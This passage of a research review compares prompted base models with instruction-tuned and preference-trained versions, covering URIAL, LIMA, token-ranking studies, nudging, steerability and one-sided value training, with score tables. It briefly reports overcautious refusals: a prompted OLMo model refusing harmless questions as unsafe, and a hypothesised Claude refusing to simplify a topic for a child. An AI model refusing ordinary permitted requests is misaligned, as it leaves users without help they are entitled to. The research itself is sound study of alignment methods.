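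The base model did much worse at higher temperatures, while its tuned version scored about the same at every setting. At a temperature of 1, a model sometimes picks an unlikely token, and one such token can turn an answer into another kind of document. Tuning apparently makes this rarer or less damaging. A prompted base model may therefore be able to act as an assistant but need more careful handling to do so reliably.

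The examples in the prompt matter more on some tests than on others. On AlpacaEval 2, which compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, Mistral-7B v0.2 won 2.9 percent of comparisons with no examples and 12.0 percent with one, after a correction for answer length.

### More examples, and better ones

Newer base models can fit hundreds of examples in their context windows. Zhao and colleagues filled these windows with up to 50 examples for Mistral-7B v0.2 and 250 for Llama-3.1-8B, drawn at random from SkillMix, a high-quality set written by GPT-4 Turbo. First-turn scores rose until the prompt held somewhere between 10 and 30 examples, then levelled off below the tuned models' scores. With more than 100 examples, Llama's score fell slightly. Second-turn scores fell as more examples were added, eventually dropping below the base models' scores with no examples.

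Choosing examples by score worked better than simply adding more. The team tried 100 candidates as a fourth example after the three in URIAL, kept the best, and repeated the search for a fifth and sixth. Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score rose from 6.95 to 7.61 with the fourth example and to 7.81 with all six, while the tuned model scored 8.27. The search used the same 80 questions as this evaluation, so some of the gain could be specific to them. On AlpacaEval 2, which was not used in the search, the win rate rose from 7.3 to 8.2 percent with all six examples.

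Earlier research on classification tasks found that examples help nearly as much with random labels as with correct ones. Zhao and colleagues changed the pairing of questions and answers in URIAL to see whether the same holds for assistants. The table gives first-turn scores on MT-Bench.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
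| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Each question with the next one's answer | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Questions with answers to others of the same type | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Questions with answers to another type | 4.13 | 3.73 |

Answers without questions gave more than four-fifths of the benefit of the full examples. The models apparently needed the examples only to see what an assistant's answers look like, not to learn that an answer should address its question. Pairing questions with mismatched answers gave worse results than using no examples, except that Llama did about as well as with no examples when the answers came from questions of the same type. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a mismatched pair is evidence that replies in the document ignore the questions.

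The effect grew with the number of examples. With the six examples from the search, Llama scored 7.81 when they were intact and 2.13 when each question had the wrong answer. The six answers alone scored 6.98, so with that many examples the questions were contributing too.

### Repairing the second turn

URIAL's examples are all single exchanges. Lin and colleagues published a sample conversation to show that URIAL could handle several turns. In it, Llama-2-7B gave a cocktail recipe and then began its second and fourth replies with another "Hello!" It was copying how the examples open, although a greeting no longer fitted.

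If the weakness comes from using single-exchange examples, longer examples should reduce it. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o add a follow-up question and answer to three SkillMix examples. They then added these to URIAL's three single-exchange examples, with each group under its own heading. Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.71, closing 58 percent of the gap to its tuned version. Mistral-7B v0.2's score rose from 5.55 to 6.31, closing 46 percent of the gap. Using six two-turn examples instead of three did not help further. Extending URIAL's own examples to two turns, without adding any others, raised the second-turn scores less, to 6.44 for Llama and 5.68 for Mistral.

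The single-turn examples also harm tuned models. When Zhao and colleagues gave the original URIAL prompt to the tuned version of Mistral-7B v0.2, the model's second-turn score fell from 7.18 to 6.48. Some of the second-turn gap in the main comparison therefore comes from the prompt, which only the base models had to use.

### Why the two evaluations disagree

The two studies' results are more alike than their averages suggest. Both studies tested URIAL on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B and the first version of Mistral-7B. On both the URIAL team's own test and the first turn of MT-Bench, the prompted model scored higher than its fine-tuned counterpart for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, and lower for Llama-2-7B. The disagreement comes mostly from second turns, which Lin and colleagues did not score, and from newer models.

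Among the largest Llama models, the tuned version improved much more from one generation to the next than the prompted one. Between Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, the tuned first-turn score rose from 7.37 to 8.96, while the score with URIAL rose from 7.61 to 7.71. The gains were similar for the smaller models, where the tuned score rose by 1.15 points from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3-8B and the score with URIAL by 1.09. Meta may have improved its post-training more at the larger size, or URIAL may suit Llama-3-70B less well than the models it was developed on, but the scores alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

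The URIAL team's scale also leaves little room to distinguish strong models. Llama-2-70B with URIAL averaged 4.74 on that scale and GPT-4 averaged 4.80, but on MT-Bench they scored 7.11 and 8.99. MT-Bench includes more tasks that are hard to answer well through style alone. Three of its eight categories are coding, mathematics and reasoning. Llama-3-70B with URIAL trailed its tuned version by about 3.5 points in both coding and mathematics.

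Style strongly affects the grades that Lin and colleagues used. In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a single example in the prompt improved a base model's answers on six such grades. They had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in 20 examples of ordinary questions to be longer, more human in tone, and divided into an introduction, steps and a summary. The average benefit per example rose from 0.18 to 1.02 points. The largest change was in engagement, which the original examples lowered by 0.56 points and the rewritten ones raised by 1.32.

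URIAL's examples have all of these features, so a test that grades clarity, depth and engagement suits it well. A good grade for style has some value, since users care about tone and structure. But the same long, cheerful, numbered answer would suit the frightened parent badly, and none of the grades depends on who is asking.

The rewriting raised safety by only 0.08 to 0.14 points, whereas examples of an assistant refusing a harmful request and offering other help raised it by about 2 points. Askell and colleagues had found some improvement in harmlessness without any refusals in the prompt, but they measured which of two given responses a model favoured, and recognising the safer response may be easier than writing one.

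### Separating SFT from preference training

Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored 4.44 to URIAL's 4.63, had been through SFT only, so that result doesn't test preference training. Llama-2-chat had been through both SFT and preference training. When a prompted base model matches it, as Llama-2-70B roughly did, a prompt can replace both stages on that test. When the prompted model loses, as with GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, it could be lacking training on demonstrations, preference judgments or both.

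Zhao and colleagues compared using the same SkillMix examples as a prompt and as SFT data. With up to 50 examples, Mistral-7B v0.2 had nearly the same first-turn score either way. Llama-3.1-8B did better with prompting at 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match it.

SFT was clearly better than prompting with examples in the second turn. Additional SFT examples raised Mistral's score almost to that of the official tuned model, even though each example was a single exchange. Adding more of the same examples to a prompt lowered the score. A base model's weakness in second turns is therefore not good evidence that it needs preference training, because fine-tuning on a few thousand demonstrations could fix most of it. However, GPT-4 Turbo wrote those demonstrations, so the SFT model was imitating a model that had been through preference training.

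Huang and colleagues compared all three treatments on the same Llama-2 base models. They trained their own SFT versions on LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully written examples, and on about 56,000 Alpaca examples with answers by GPT-4. The table shows results for the 70B model. The IFEval column averages four measures of how well the model follows the benchmark's checkable instructions.

| Version of Llama-2-70B | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | IFEval |
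|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no added prompt | 4.05 | 2.88 | 30.9 |
| Base with URIAL | 6.34 | 4.34 | 31.1 |
| SFT on LIMA | 5.85 | 3.50 | 31.0 |
| SFT on Alpaca | 6.64 | 3.03 | 43.5 |
| Official chat model (SFT and RLHF) | 6.65 | 5.98 | 45.5 |

The model trained with SFT on Alpaca, without preference training, came close to the official chat model on first turns and on IFEval. On second turns it fell far behind, and even the prompted base model did better. This conflicts with the result for Mistral, but the two studies differ in base model, data and training method, so it remains unclear how much SFT alone helps in longer conversations.

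SFT was also less effective on the smallest model. On IFEval, the 7B version trained on Alpaca scored 27.4, while the official chat model scored 41.5. The difference may come from RLHF or from Meta's SFT data. According to Han, Meta used about 28,000 demonstrations and 2.9 million preference comparisons. None of these studies had the checkpoint from just before RLHF, which would be needed to isolate the effect of those comparisons.

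URIAL barely changed the largest model's IFEval score but lowered the 7B model's from 26.5 to 20.6 and the 13B model's from 30.0 to 25.0. This may be because the examples in the prompt demonstrate a fixed format, which can conflict with the format the user asks for. If so, a prompt can make a base model more like an assistant in general but less responsive to the user's specific request.

Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt. On the URIAL team's test, every version with examples beat every version without them, and the 7B model with examples even beat the 70B model with only the system prompt and formatting. For the two smaller models, adding the system prompt made answers safer but less helpful.

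Prompting the base model also beat the chat model on two other tests. The 70B base model with URIAL answered 34.3 percent of factual questions correctly, compared with 29.4 percent for the chat model, and scored 46.9 against 41.3 on a test of using software tools. On the factual questions, though, the base model without URIAL did best, at 42.2 percent, and SFT on LIMA scored 34.0 percent, about the same as URIAL. An answer counted only if it appeared in the first sentence, which penalises responses that open with a polite preamble. These results are weak evidence that preference training in particular makes a model's knowledge harder to access.

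### Tests on newer base models

Few studies seem to have repeated these comparisons on newer models. The most useful is *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025), which tested URIAL in English on four base models from two families, Llama and the European multilingual EuroLLM. The tuned Llama models had been through preference training, but the tuned EuroLLM models had not. GPT-4o graded the responses on the same 1 to 5 scale, and the averages here leave out safety.

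| Base model | Average: URIAL | Average: tuned | Safety: URIAL | Safety: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.85 | 4.62 | 4.79 | 4.93 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 4.27 | 4.29 | 4.98 | 5.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.70 | 4.20 | 3.51 | 4.53 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 2.96 | 3.28 | 3.23 | 1.63 |

With the URIAL prompt, the larger EuroLLM base model nearly matched its tuned version, but the larger Llama base model scored 0.77 points below its tuned version. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest preference training as one possible reason for the contrast. It could explain only part of it, because the two base models also responded differently to the prompt. The tuned Llama scored 0.33 points higher than the tuned EuroLLM, while the prompted Llama scored 0.42 points lower than the prompted EuroLLM. The difference between the prompted models, which had no post-training, therefore accounts for more than half of the difference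 between the two gaps. The rest could come from preference training, better SFT data or a stronger base model.

In both families, the smaller models did worse with URIAL, and the drop from larger to smaller models was greater with the prompt than after tuning. When the team translated the questions and examples into French and Spanish, the prompted models' average score fell, while the tuned models' average stayed at 4.45. Llama's safety score with URIAL dropped by 1.24 points in Spanish. The prompt was otherwise the same, so a prompt that makes a base model safe for English speakers may not make it safe for speakers of other languages.

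According to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), nobody can rule out that the pretraining data of recent base models such as Llama and Mistral contains chatbot text. Such text should make newer base models easier to prompt, but the results on MT-Bench are mixed. URIAL worked better on Llama-3-8B than on Llama-2-7B, but on Llama-3-70B it worked hardly better than on Llama-2-70B in the first turn, and worse in the second. The newest base models in any of these comparisons date from 2024, so the comparisons do not establish how well prompting would work on the base models behind the assistants of late 2026.

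## Token-by-token comparisons of base and tuned models

A prompted base model may score badly because of its prompt. Comparing the probabilities that a base model and its tuned version assign to the same next token shows more directly what post-training changed. Much of this work tests the superficial alignment hypothesis.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough for alignment. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, using the ordinary SFT loss and no preference training. Of these pairs, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum. The team wrote another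 200 in a uniform, helpful tone and took 50 from an existing collection. LLaMA's pretraining text predates ChatGPT, so chatbot text in the pretraining data is less of a concern here than in later studies.

Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of commercial assistants, and rated LIMA's as good or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Text-davinci-003 had been through RLHF, but it started from a different base model, so the result does not isolate the effect of RLHF. When Huang and colleagues later trained Llama-2-70B on the same 1,000 examples, it scored below Meta's chat model, especially on second turns.

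LIMA also used human preferences, although the model never trained on a comparison between two responses. Readers' votes helped select much of its data. Zhou and colleagues took only top Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10, and they picked the Reddit stories from the most upvoted posts.

The experiment is still good evidence that a small amount of SFT can produce a capable general assistant. LIMA was less successful with harmful requests, for which its training set had only 13 examples. It responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when that intent was implicit.

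More examples do help on some tasks. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing amounts of data. Performance on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several facts rose as a power law in the number of examples. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) cites their finding that style stops improving after as few as 100 examples while reasoning keeps improving. In its own experiments on OLMo 2 1B, a little SFT on form alone was enough for reinforcement learning to then improve the reasoning.

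### Ranking the tuned model's tokens

Before designing the URIAL prompt, Lin and colleagues looked for the individual tokens that tuning changes:

1. The tuned model answers a question, always choosing its most likely next token.
2. At each position, the base model receives the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and ranks every possible next token.
3. The position is "unshifted" if the base model ranks the tuned model's choice first, "marginal" if it ranks it second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks it lower.

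Across 1,000 questions, the base version of Llama-2-7B ranked the chat version's token first at 77.7 percent of positions and in the top three at 92.2 percent. Two other pairs, whose tuned models had only SFT, also had few shifted positions, so the pattern is not specific to preference training.

Many of the shifted tokens were greetings, connectives, list markers and words that begin a refusal or warning, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "cannot". Factual words mostly did not shift. In a sample answer about a dog breed, the base model already ranked "Chihuahua" first. The differences were largest at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice had an average rank better than fifth in the base model's ranking. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant and the knowledge comes from pretraining.

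*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why the differences between base and tuned models are concentrated at the start of an answer. Training only weakly affects the probability of a token that is already very likely. Given the opening of an answer, a base model predicts the rest fairly well, so SFT or DPO has little left to correct. The paper proves, under an assumption about the base model, that this persists over many training steps.

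### A few tokens can change the whole answer

In Lin and colleagues' procedure, the base model predicts each token from the tuned model's preceding text. At position 50, the first 49 tokens of the answer came from the tuned model, so agreement there shows that the base model can continue an answer that another model started. At the rates above, the base model would have ranked a different token first at about 45 positions in a 200-token answer. If it generated the answer by itself, it could depart from the tuned model's answer at the first of these positions and not return to it.

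The share of changed tokens also says little about the size of the change, because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. For a tuned model π and a base model π₀,

log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] = Σ_t log [π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π₀(y_t | x, y_<t)]

where y_<t is the answer before position t. Suppose that the tuned model is certain of all 200 tokens. The base model is equally certain of 196, but gives each of the other four a probability of 1 percent. The models agree on 98 percent of tokens, yet the base model would write that answer only once in 100 million attempts. This is a difference of 18.4 nats, which is a large change.

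The calculation overstates the difference if the four tokens are stylistic choices, since a base model that writes "Hi" where the tuned model writes "Hello" can go on to give an equally good answer. The calculation is more realistic if the four tokens determine what the answer will be about, or whether the model will answer at all.

Refusals are a clear case of the second kind. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave models 330 harmful instructions and in some runs made every answer start with a fixed phrase. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

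| Model | No fixed opening | Opening "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 68.6 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, tuned | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-7B, base | 85.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-7B, tuned | 2.1 | 0 |

When the researchers supplied the first few words of a refusal, the base models became about as safe as the tuned ones. They had evidently learned in pretraining how a refusal continues. But all the requests were harmful, and the researchers used the same opening for each. Those words would probably have made a base model turn away the ten-year-old asking about her brother's seizure. A context-appropriate model has to choose when to begin a refusal, and in this experiment the researchers made that choice for the base models.

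*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, tested the importance of individual tokens by swapping them between Qwen2.5-32B and versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked mathematics. The next-token distribution was almost unchanged at more than 83 percent of positions under one training recipe and more than 98 percent under another. Yet inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions gradually recovered the gains from training. Inserting a similarly small number of base-model tokens into the trained model's solutions reduced accuracy to the base level. The training used no preference judgments, but the result shows that changing a few tokens can greatly change performance.

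*The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' ranking to models trained for mathematics and procedural reasoning. After SFT, 78.9 percent of positions were unshifted, compared with 77.7 percent for Llama-2-chat. Reinforcement learning shifted fewer positions than SFT. Since training for reasoning leaves nearly the same share of tokens unshifted, a high share is not evidence that tuning changed only style.

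### The preference stage on its own

The early shifts in Llama-2-chat could come from either SFT or RLHF. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) examined the preference stage separately by comparing a model trained with DPO to the model it started from. They found that the two differed most in the early tokens of a response.

The preference datasets had a similar pattern, with much of the difference between preferred and rejected responses visible early. The team trained reward models on responses cut off partway through, then tested how often the models favoured the better of two responses. On one dataset, accuracy was 75.9 percent after training on whole responses, 76.4 percent with the first 40 percent of each response, and 69.9 percent with the first quarter. On another, training on only the first half raised accuracy from 66.0 to 72.2 percent.

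Qi, Qiu and colleagues warn that training on shortened responses may improve test scores while moving a model further from what people value. Shortening the answer to the frightened parent, for example, could remove the instruction to call an ambulance after five minutes, which might well come in the second half.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how far each stage narrows a model's choices. Their measure, the branching factor, is the exponential of the average entropy per token and can be read as the number of plausible next tokens. Tuning typically reduced it by a factor of two to five, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response.

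On a story-writing task, the effect of each training stage on the branching factor varied by model. In OLMo 2 7B, SFT lowered it by 42.3 percent and DPO by 20.5 percent. In the 13B version, SFT lowered it by 14.9 percent and DPO by 25.6 percent. In a third set of checkpoints, SFT lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or the RLHF algorithm PPO then lowered it to 2.17.

One of their experiments changed the context partway through a task. Models with a half-finished plan received a message that either an event had invalidated part of it or all was going as expected. The branching factor was higher after the first message, but the difference was smaller in more heavily tuned models. Those models might have concentrated probability on the right new step or on continuing the old plan, and the branching factor alone cannot distinguish the two.

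### Recovering whole responses

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) avoided the problem of the borrowed opening by having base models write complete answers. The study used Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on two sets of open-ended questions, 434 on disputed topics and 50 from the LIMA collection. It then checked whether any of five answers from the prompted base model was similar to an answer from its tuned version.

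They measured vocabulary overlap, the number of word stems two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. Each row of the table except the last shows the overlap between the best of five answers and one answer by Llama-2-chat. The last row shows the average overlap between Llama-2-chat's own answers to the same question.

| Source of the answer | Disputed topics | LIMA questions |
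|---|---|---|
| Base model, question only | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Base model with URIAL | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Base model with examples answered by Llama-2-chat | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| The same type of examples, plus a summary of the target answer | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, a different tuned model | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Llama-2-chat compared with itself | 0.36 | 0.34 |

With the summaries, the base model's best answers were nearly as close to Llama-2-chat's answers as those were to each other. Lake and colleagues conclude that base models can already produce the behaviour of tuned ones. However, the comparison favours the base model because it sets the best of five answers against an average. The base model's averages were 0.25 and 0.28.

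The summaries also revealed much of the answer, because GPT-4 wrote each one from the tuned model's answer to the same question the base model had to answer. For URIAL's question about the friend who stole money, the summary already said that revenge would be wrong and listed talking, mediation and reporting the theft as alternatives, so the base model only had to put that advice into words.

The Mistral row helps separate the effect of the examples from that of the summaries. With examples alone, the base model's answers were about as close to Llama-2-chat's as those of another tuned model. So the examples were enough to make it write like an assistant in general, and the summaries added some of what was particular to Llama-2-chat. The summaries did not make the answers better. On the disputed topics, GPT-4 rated helpfulness at 4.41 out of 5 with examples chosen for similarity to the question,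 4.38 with summaries and 4.78 for the tuned model.

Deciding what to say is often the difficult part of context-appropriate behaviour. A summary with advice for the parent to lay the boy on his side, time the seizure and call an ambulance if it lasts would give the base model the judgment that such a test should measure.

Lake and colleagues also examined what tuning removes. When the base model's answers contained information missing from Llama-2-chat's, those answers tended to be unhelpful. On disputed topics, the base model usually answered yes or no, while the tuned model more often presented both sides in one long answer. This suggests that, at least for these questions, tuning makes answers less different from each other but includes some of the lost diversity within each answer. An answer that presents both sides may suit a curious adult better than a child.

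### Steering a large base model with a small tuned one

Another method gives the base model a few words, only where it is uncertain. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) showed that this uncertainty predicts where the base and tuned models differ. On school mathematics problems, when Llama-2-70B gave its top token a probability below 10 percent, its choice differed from its tuned version's more than 90 percent of the time.

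In their method, the large base model generates text until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, usually 30 or 40 percent. A much smaller tuned model then adds one word, and the base model resumes. The small model also determines when the answer ends. It typically contributes about 10 percent of the tokens, many of them formatting or transitions such as "Sure," and "So, let's".

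The table gives average scores on 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge. The large and small Llama-2 models have 70 billion and 7 billion parameters, the Gemma-2 models have 27 billion and 2 billion, and the OLMo models have 7 billion and 1 billion.

| Version | Llama-2 | Gemma-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 33.8 | 12.4 | 28.9 |
| Large base model with URIAL | 47.6 | 59.8 | 16.2 |
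| Small tuned model | 42.5 | 55.7 | 31.3 |
| Large base model nudged by the small tuned model | 57.9 | 70.3 | 40.8 |
| Large tuned model | 56.7 | 74.4 | 39.2 |

The nudged models performed about as well as the large tuned ones. A larger nudging model helped only slightly, while a larger base model helped a lot, so most of the ability evidently came from the base model. Nudging also beat URIAL on all three model families, although the two were close on open-ended requests. With URIAL, OLMo refused harmless questions as unsafe. URIAL uses the same fixed prompt for every question, whereas the small model's guidance depends on the question.

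This advantage also limits what nudging can show about preference training. The small Llama-2 model had itself been through RLHF, so the method still depends on preference training, but in a different model. To isolate the preference stage, researchers could compare the same base model nudged by a small model saved before that stage and by one saved after it.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct nudging the 70B base model. Most of the nudges came early, and the base model's branching factor then fell. They think this supports the view that tuning steers a model into narrow continuations that the base model already contains. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that switches between a base model and its tuned version during an answer. The system balanced quality and variety better than either model alone, so the base model contributed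 something that the tuned one had partly lost.

### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

All these studies leave "superficial" loosely defined. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that earlier work showed only that simple methods succeed to some degree. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring how much information someone has to add to a model to reach a given score:

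C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights and P a program that can use those weights. A program might contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, in compressed form. On this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

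No procedure can compute the true minimum, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for the shortest programs they could find. The base models they tested solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of school mathematics problems without help. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2 percent. Most of these experiments used checkpoints from the end of the first pretraining stage, before Olmo 3's midtraining, which includes instruction data.

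Following instructions took more information, with the best IFEval scores requiring slightly more than 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes. Prompts gave modest gains at the shortest lengths, training examples did best at medium lengths, and the longest programs on the curve were always weight changes.

Before post-training, Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits of added information to reach its best mathematics score and 25 million to reach its best IFEval score. After post-training, adding more than about 10,000 bits made little difference to either score. Post-training had apparently stored in the weights most of the information that a user would otherwise have to supply. However, it included training data for both tests, which could explain part of the effect, and the comparison does not separate the effects of SFT and preference training.

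The measure counts only the finished program, not the data or search that produced it. Suppose a developer writes 1,024 candidate prompts and uses thousands of preference judgments to find the best. Identifying that prompt on the list takes 10 bits, however many judgments the developer used. A short program therefore shows that the model needs little added information, but not that anyone could have found that information without human preferences.

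### What "already present" establishes

There is strong evidence that pretraining supplies most of the knowledge in a tuned model's answers, and the ability to continue many kinds of answer once they have begun. This counts against the view that preference training creates these abilities. It does not show that training is unnecessary, and the original hypothesis was not that it is. LIMA still needed 1,000 SFT examples.

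A base model could probably continue any of three opening phrases in answer to the question about febrile seizures: "Go and get a grown-up", "Lay him on his side" or "Simple febrile seizures are". The answer suits its reader only if the model picks the right opening. In most of these experiments, the base model had help with that choice, from the tuned model in Lin and colleagues' rankings, the researchers in the refusal test, a summary in Lake and colleagues' closest matches, and a small tuned model in nudging.

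A more direct test would use no text from tuned models. Researchers could measure how much changing the reader shifts the log-odds of each opening in the base model, the SFT model and the preference-trained model. If the shift were larger after preference training than after SFT, preference training would have made the model more responsive to its reader, even though the base model could already produce every word of the answer.

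## Following a context that contradicts the model's default

Sterken and Kirkpatrick argue that training a model on general norms gives it a fixed persona that cannot fit local norms. Their argument has four premises:

- Developers train assistants towards a few general norms, mainly helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.
- People adjust such norms to the situation. A professor makes fun of himself at a conference dinner but speaks formally in his keynote, and a doctor may withhold a terminal diagnosis out of compassion.
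- A trained model applies its norms in the same way everywhere.
- Users cannot change those norms by talking to the model.

Few people would dispute that developers train towards general norms and that people adjust theirs, but a trained model may not apply its norms uniformly, because one norm can require different behaviour in different situations. Being helpful means using short words with the ten-year-old and technical ones with the clinician. Sterken and Kirkpatrick suggest that Claude might refuse to simplify a complex topic for a child because it puts honesty ahead of accessibility, but this is an illustration rather than a test result.

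They also attribute the fixed persona to several causes, not preference training alone. They say that reinforcement learning favours broad norms over local ones, but also that fine-tuning on academic writing could leave a model too formal for casual talk, and that a system prompt can lock in a persona. An operator can rewrite the system prompt, since it is part of the context.

Their boldest claim is that nobody can persuade a model to adopt a sarcastic tone without jailbreaking it (tricking it into bypassing its safeguards). No experiment covered here tests sarcasm in ordinary conversation, but tuned models have made larger changes than that. Bigelow and colleagues got a tuned Llama model to answer as a narcissist would, though they did so by filling its prompt with up to 128 answers in character, which is unlike ordinary dialogue. Before Dierking and colleagues trained it further, OpenAI's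 released GPT-4.1 mini could argue either side of a value question when instructed to in its system prompt. It is more plausible that post-training merely makes some departures from the default harder.

### Learning a new pattern from examples

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tested this weaker claim on a wide range of tasks. They distinguish in-context steerability from capability elicitation. In capability elicitation, the context mostly indicates which of its skills a model should use, as with examples of translation. Steerability requires the model to change its predictions to fit information it could not already have, such as examples of one person's opinions.

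The test collection, Spectrum Suite, has more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. In many tasks, a model predicts how a particular person will answer a survey, rate a text or choose between two chatbot replies. In others, it generates another item for a set of similar texts, such as poems in one format, or another draw from a random distribution. Each prompt describes the task and gives some examples, and the model predicts the next output.

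The team compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried three prompt formats for each tuned model and kept the best, so an unfamiliar format is unlikely to explain a poor result. "Loss" in the table is −log p for the correct output, so a higher loss means the model gave that output a lower probability.

| Measure | Comparisons | Better after tuning | No significant change | Worse after tuning |
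|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability: accuracy | 76 | 7 | 33 | 35 |
| Steerability: loss, fixed answer options | 75 | 3 | 11 | 61 |
| Steerability: loss, free text | 144 | 2 | 25 | 117 |
| General capability: accuracy | 24 | 8 | 13 | 2 |

The published counts for accuracy add up to one less than the stated totals. Tuning often reduced steerability but rarely reduced performance on general capability tasks that used the same kind of prompt. Two of the seven gains in steerability were on predicting someone's preferences between chatbot replies, which is close to what developers train these models on.

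The loss results look worse than the accuracy results partly because tuned models are overconfident. One task gives a model up to 21 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, and asks it to predict another. Tuning raised the Gemma model's average loss from 1.50 to 4.10, which corresponds to the probability of the person's real answer falling from about 22 percent to about 1.7 percent. Accuracy fell only from 42.1 to 40.4 percent, but when the tuned model was wrong, it tended to assign a very high probability to its answer.

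Accuracy is therefore the better measure of whether a model has stopped using the examples, since overconfidence alone would not change its first choice. Some comparisons show a decline in accuracy, but nearly as many show no significant change.

Sorensen and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which they leave to future work. Tuning may create strong priors that are hard to override with examples, it may train models too heavily on tasks with one right answer, or it may overfit them to particular benchmarks. On the Bayesian account, a model with a strong prior would just need more examples. But the team limited each prompt to 1,024 tokens, which left room for only two examples in some tasks, so these tests cannot show whether a longer prompt would have closed the gap.

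Another of their experiments bears on the second explanation. They fine-tuned base models on about 3,900 sequences of capability tasks, and separately on as many from Spectrum Suite. Both kinds of training lowered average loss on the multiple-choice steerability tasks to the same level. A small amount of training on questions with one right answer evidently did not harm steerability on these tasks. Full post-training uses far more data, so the explanation could still be right at that scale.

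The comparison does not show which training stage caused the decline, because Sorensen and colleagues used the finished tuned models and had no checkpoints from between the stages.

### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues ran the training themselves, so they could vary its method and amount. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday choices, each with two reasonable answers. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students checked them.

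The questions cover six dimensions of cultural difference from social psychologist Geert Hofstede's work: acceptance of hierarchy, individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, achievement versus care, long-term versus short-term thinking, and indulgence versus restraint. For each dimension, the team trained one copy of each model towards each side, giving 12 copies per model. They held out every question about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

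They used SFT on Llama-3.1, Gemma-4 and GPT-4.1 mini, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF with a learned reward model on Llama-3.1. They then measured three things:

- **Default:** how often the model chose the trained side when the prompt did not specify one.
- **Steerability:** how often it followed both sides of a question, each when instructed to.
- **Recognition:** how often it could say which answer expressed each side, without having to endorse it.

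A model that always gave the same answer would score zero on both steerability and recognition. The table shows averages for Llama-3.1 on the test questions. For the last row, the model answers in its own words, and another language model rates how well the answer follows the instruction on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition tuning |
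|---|---|---|---|
| Default: chooses the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Steerability in free text | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

One-sided SFT almost eliminated the model's ability to choose the opposing answer on request. Steerability had fallen to 27 percent after 48 training steps, each on a single question. It also fell on topics not used in training, ending at about 1 percent.

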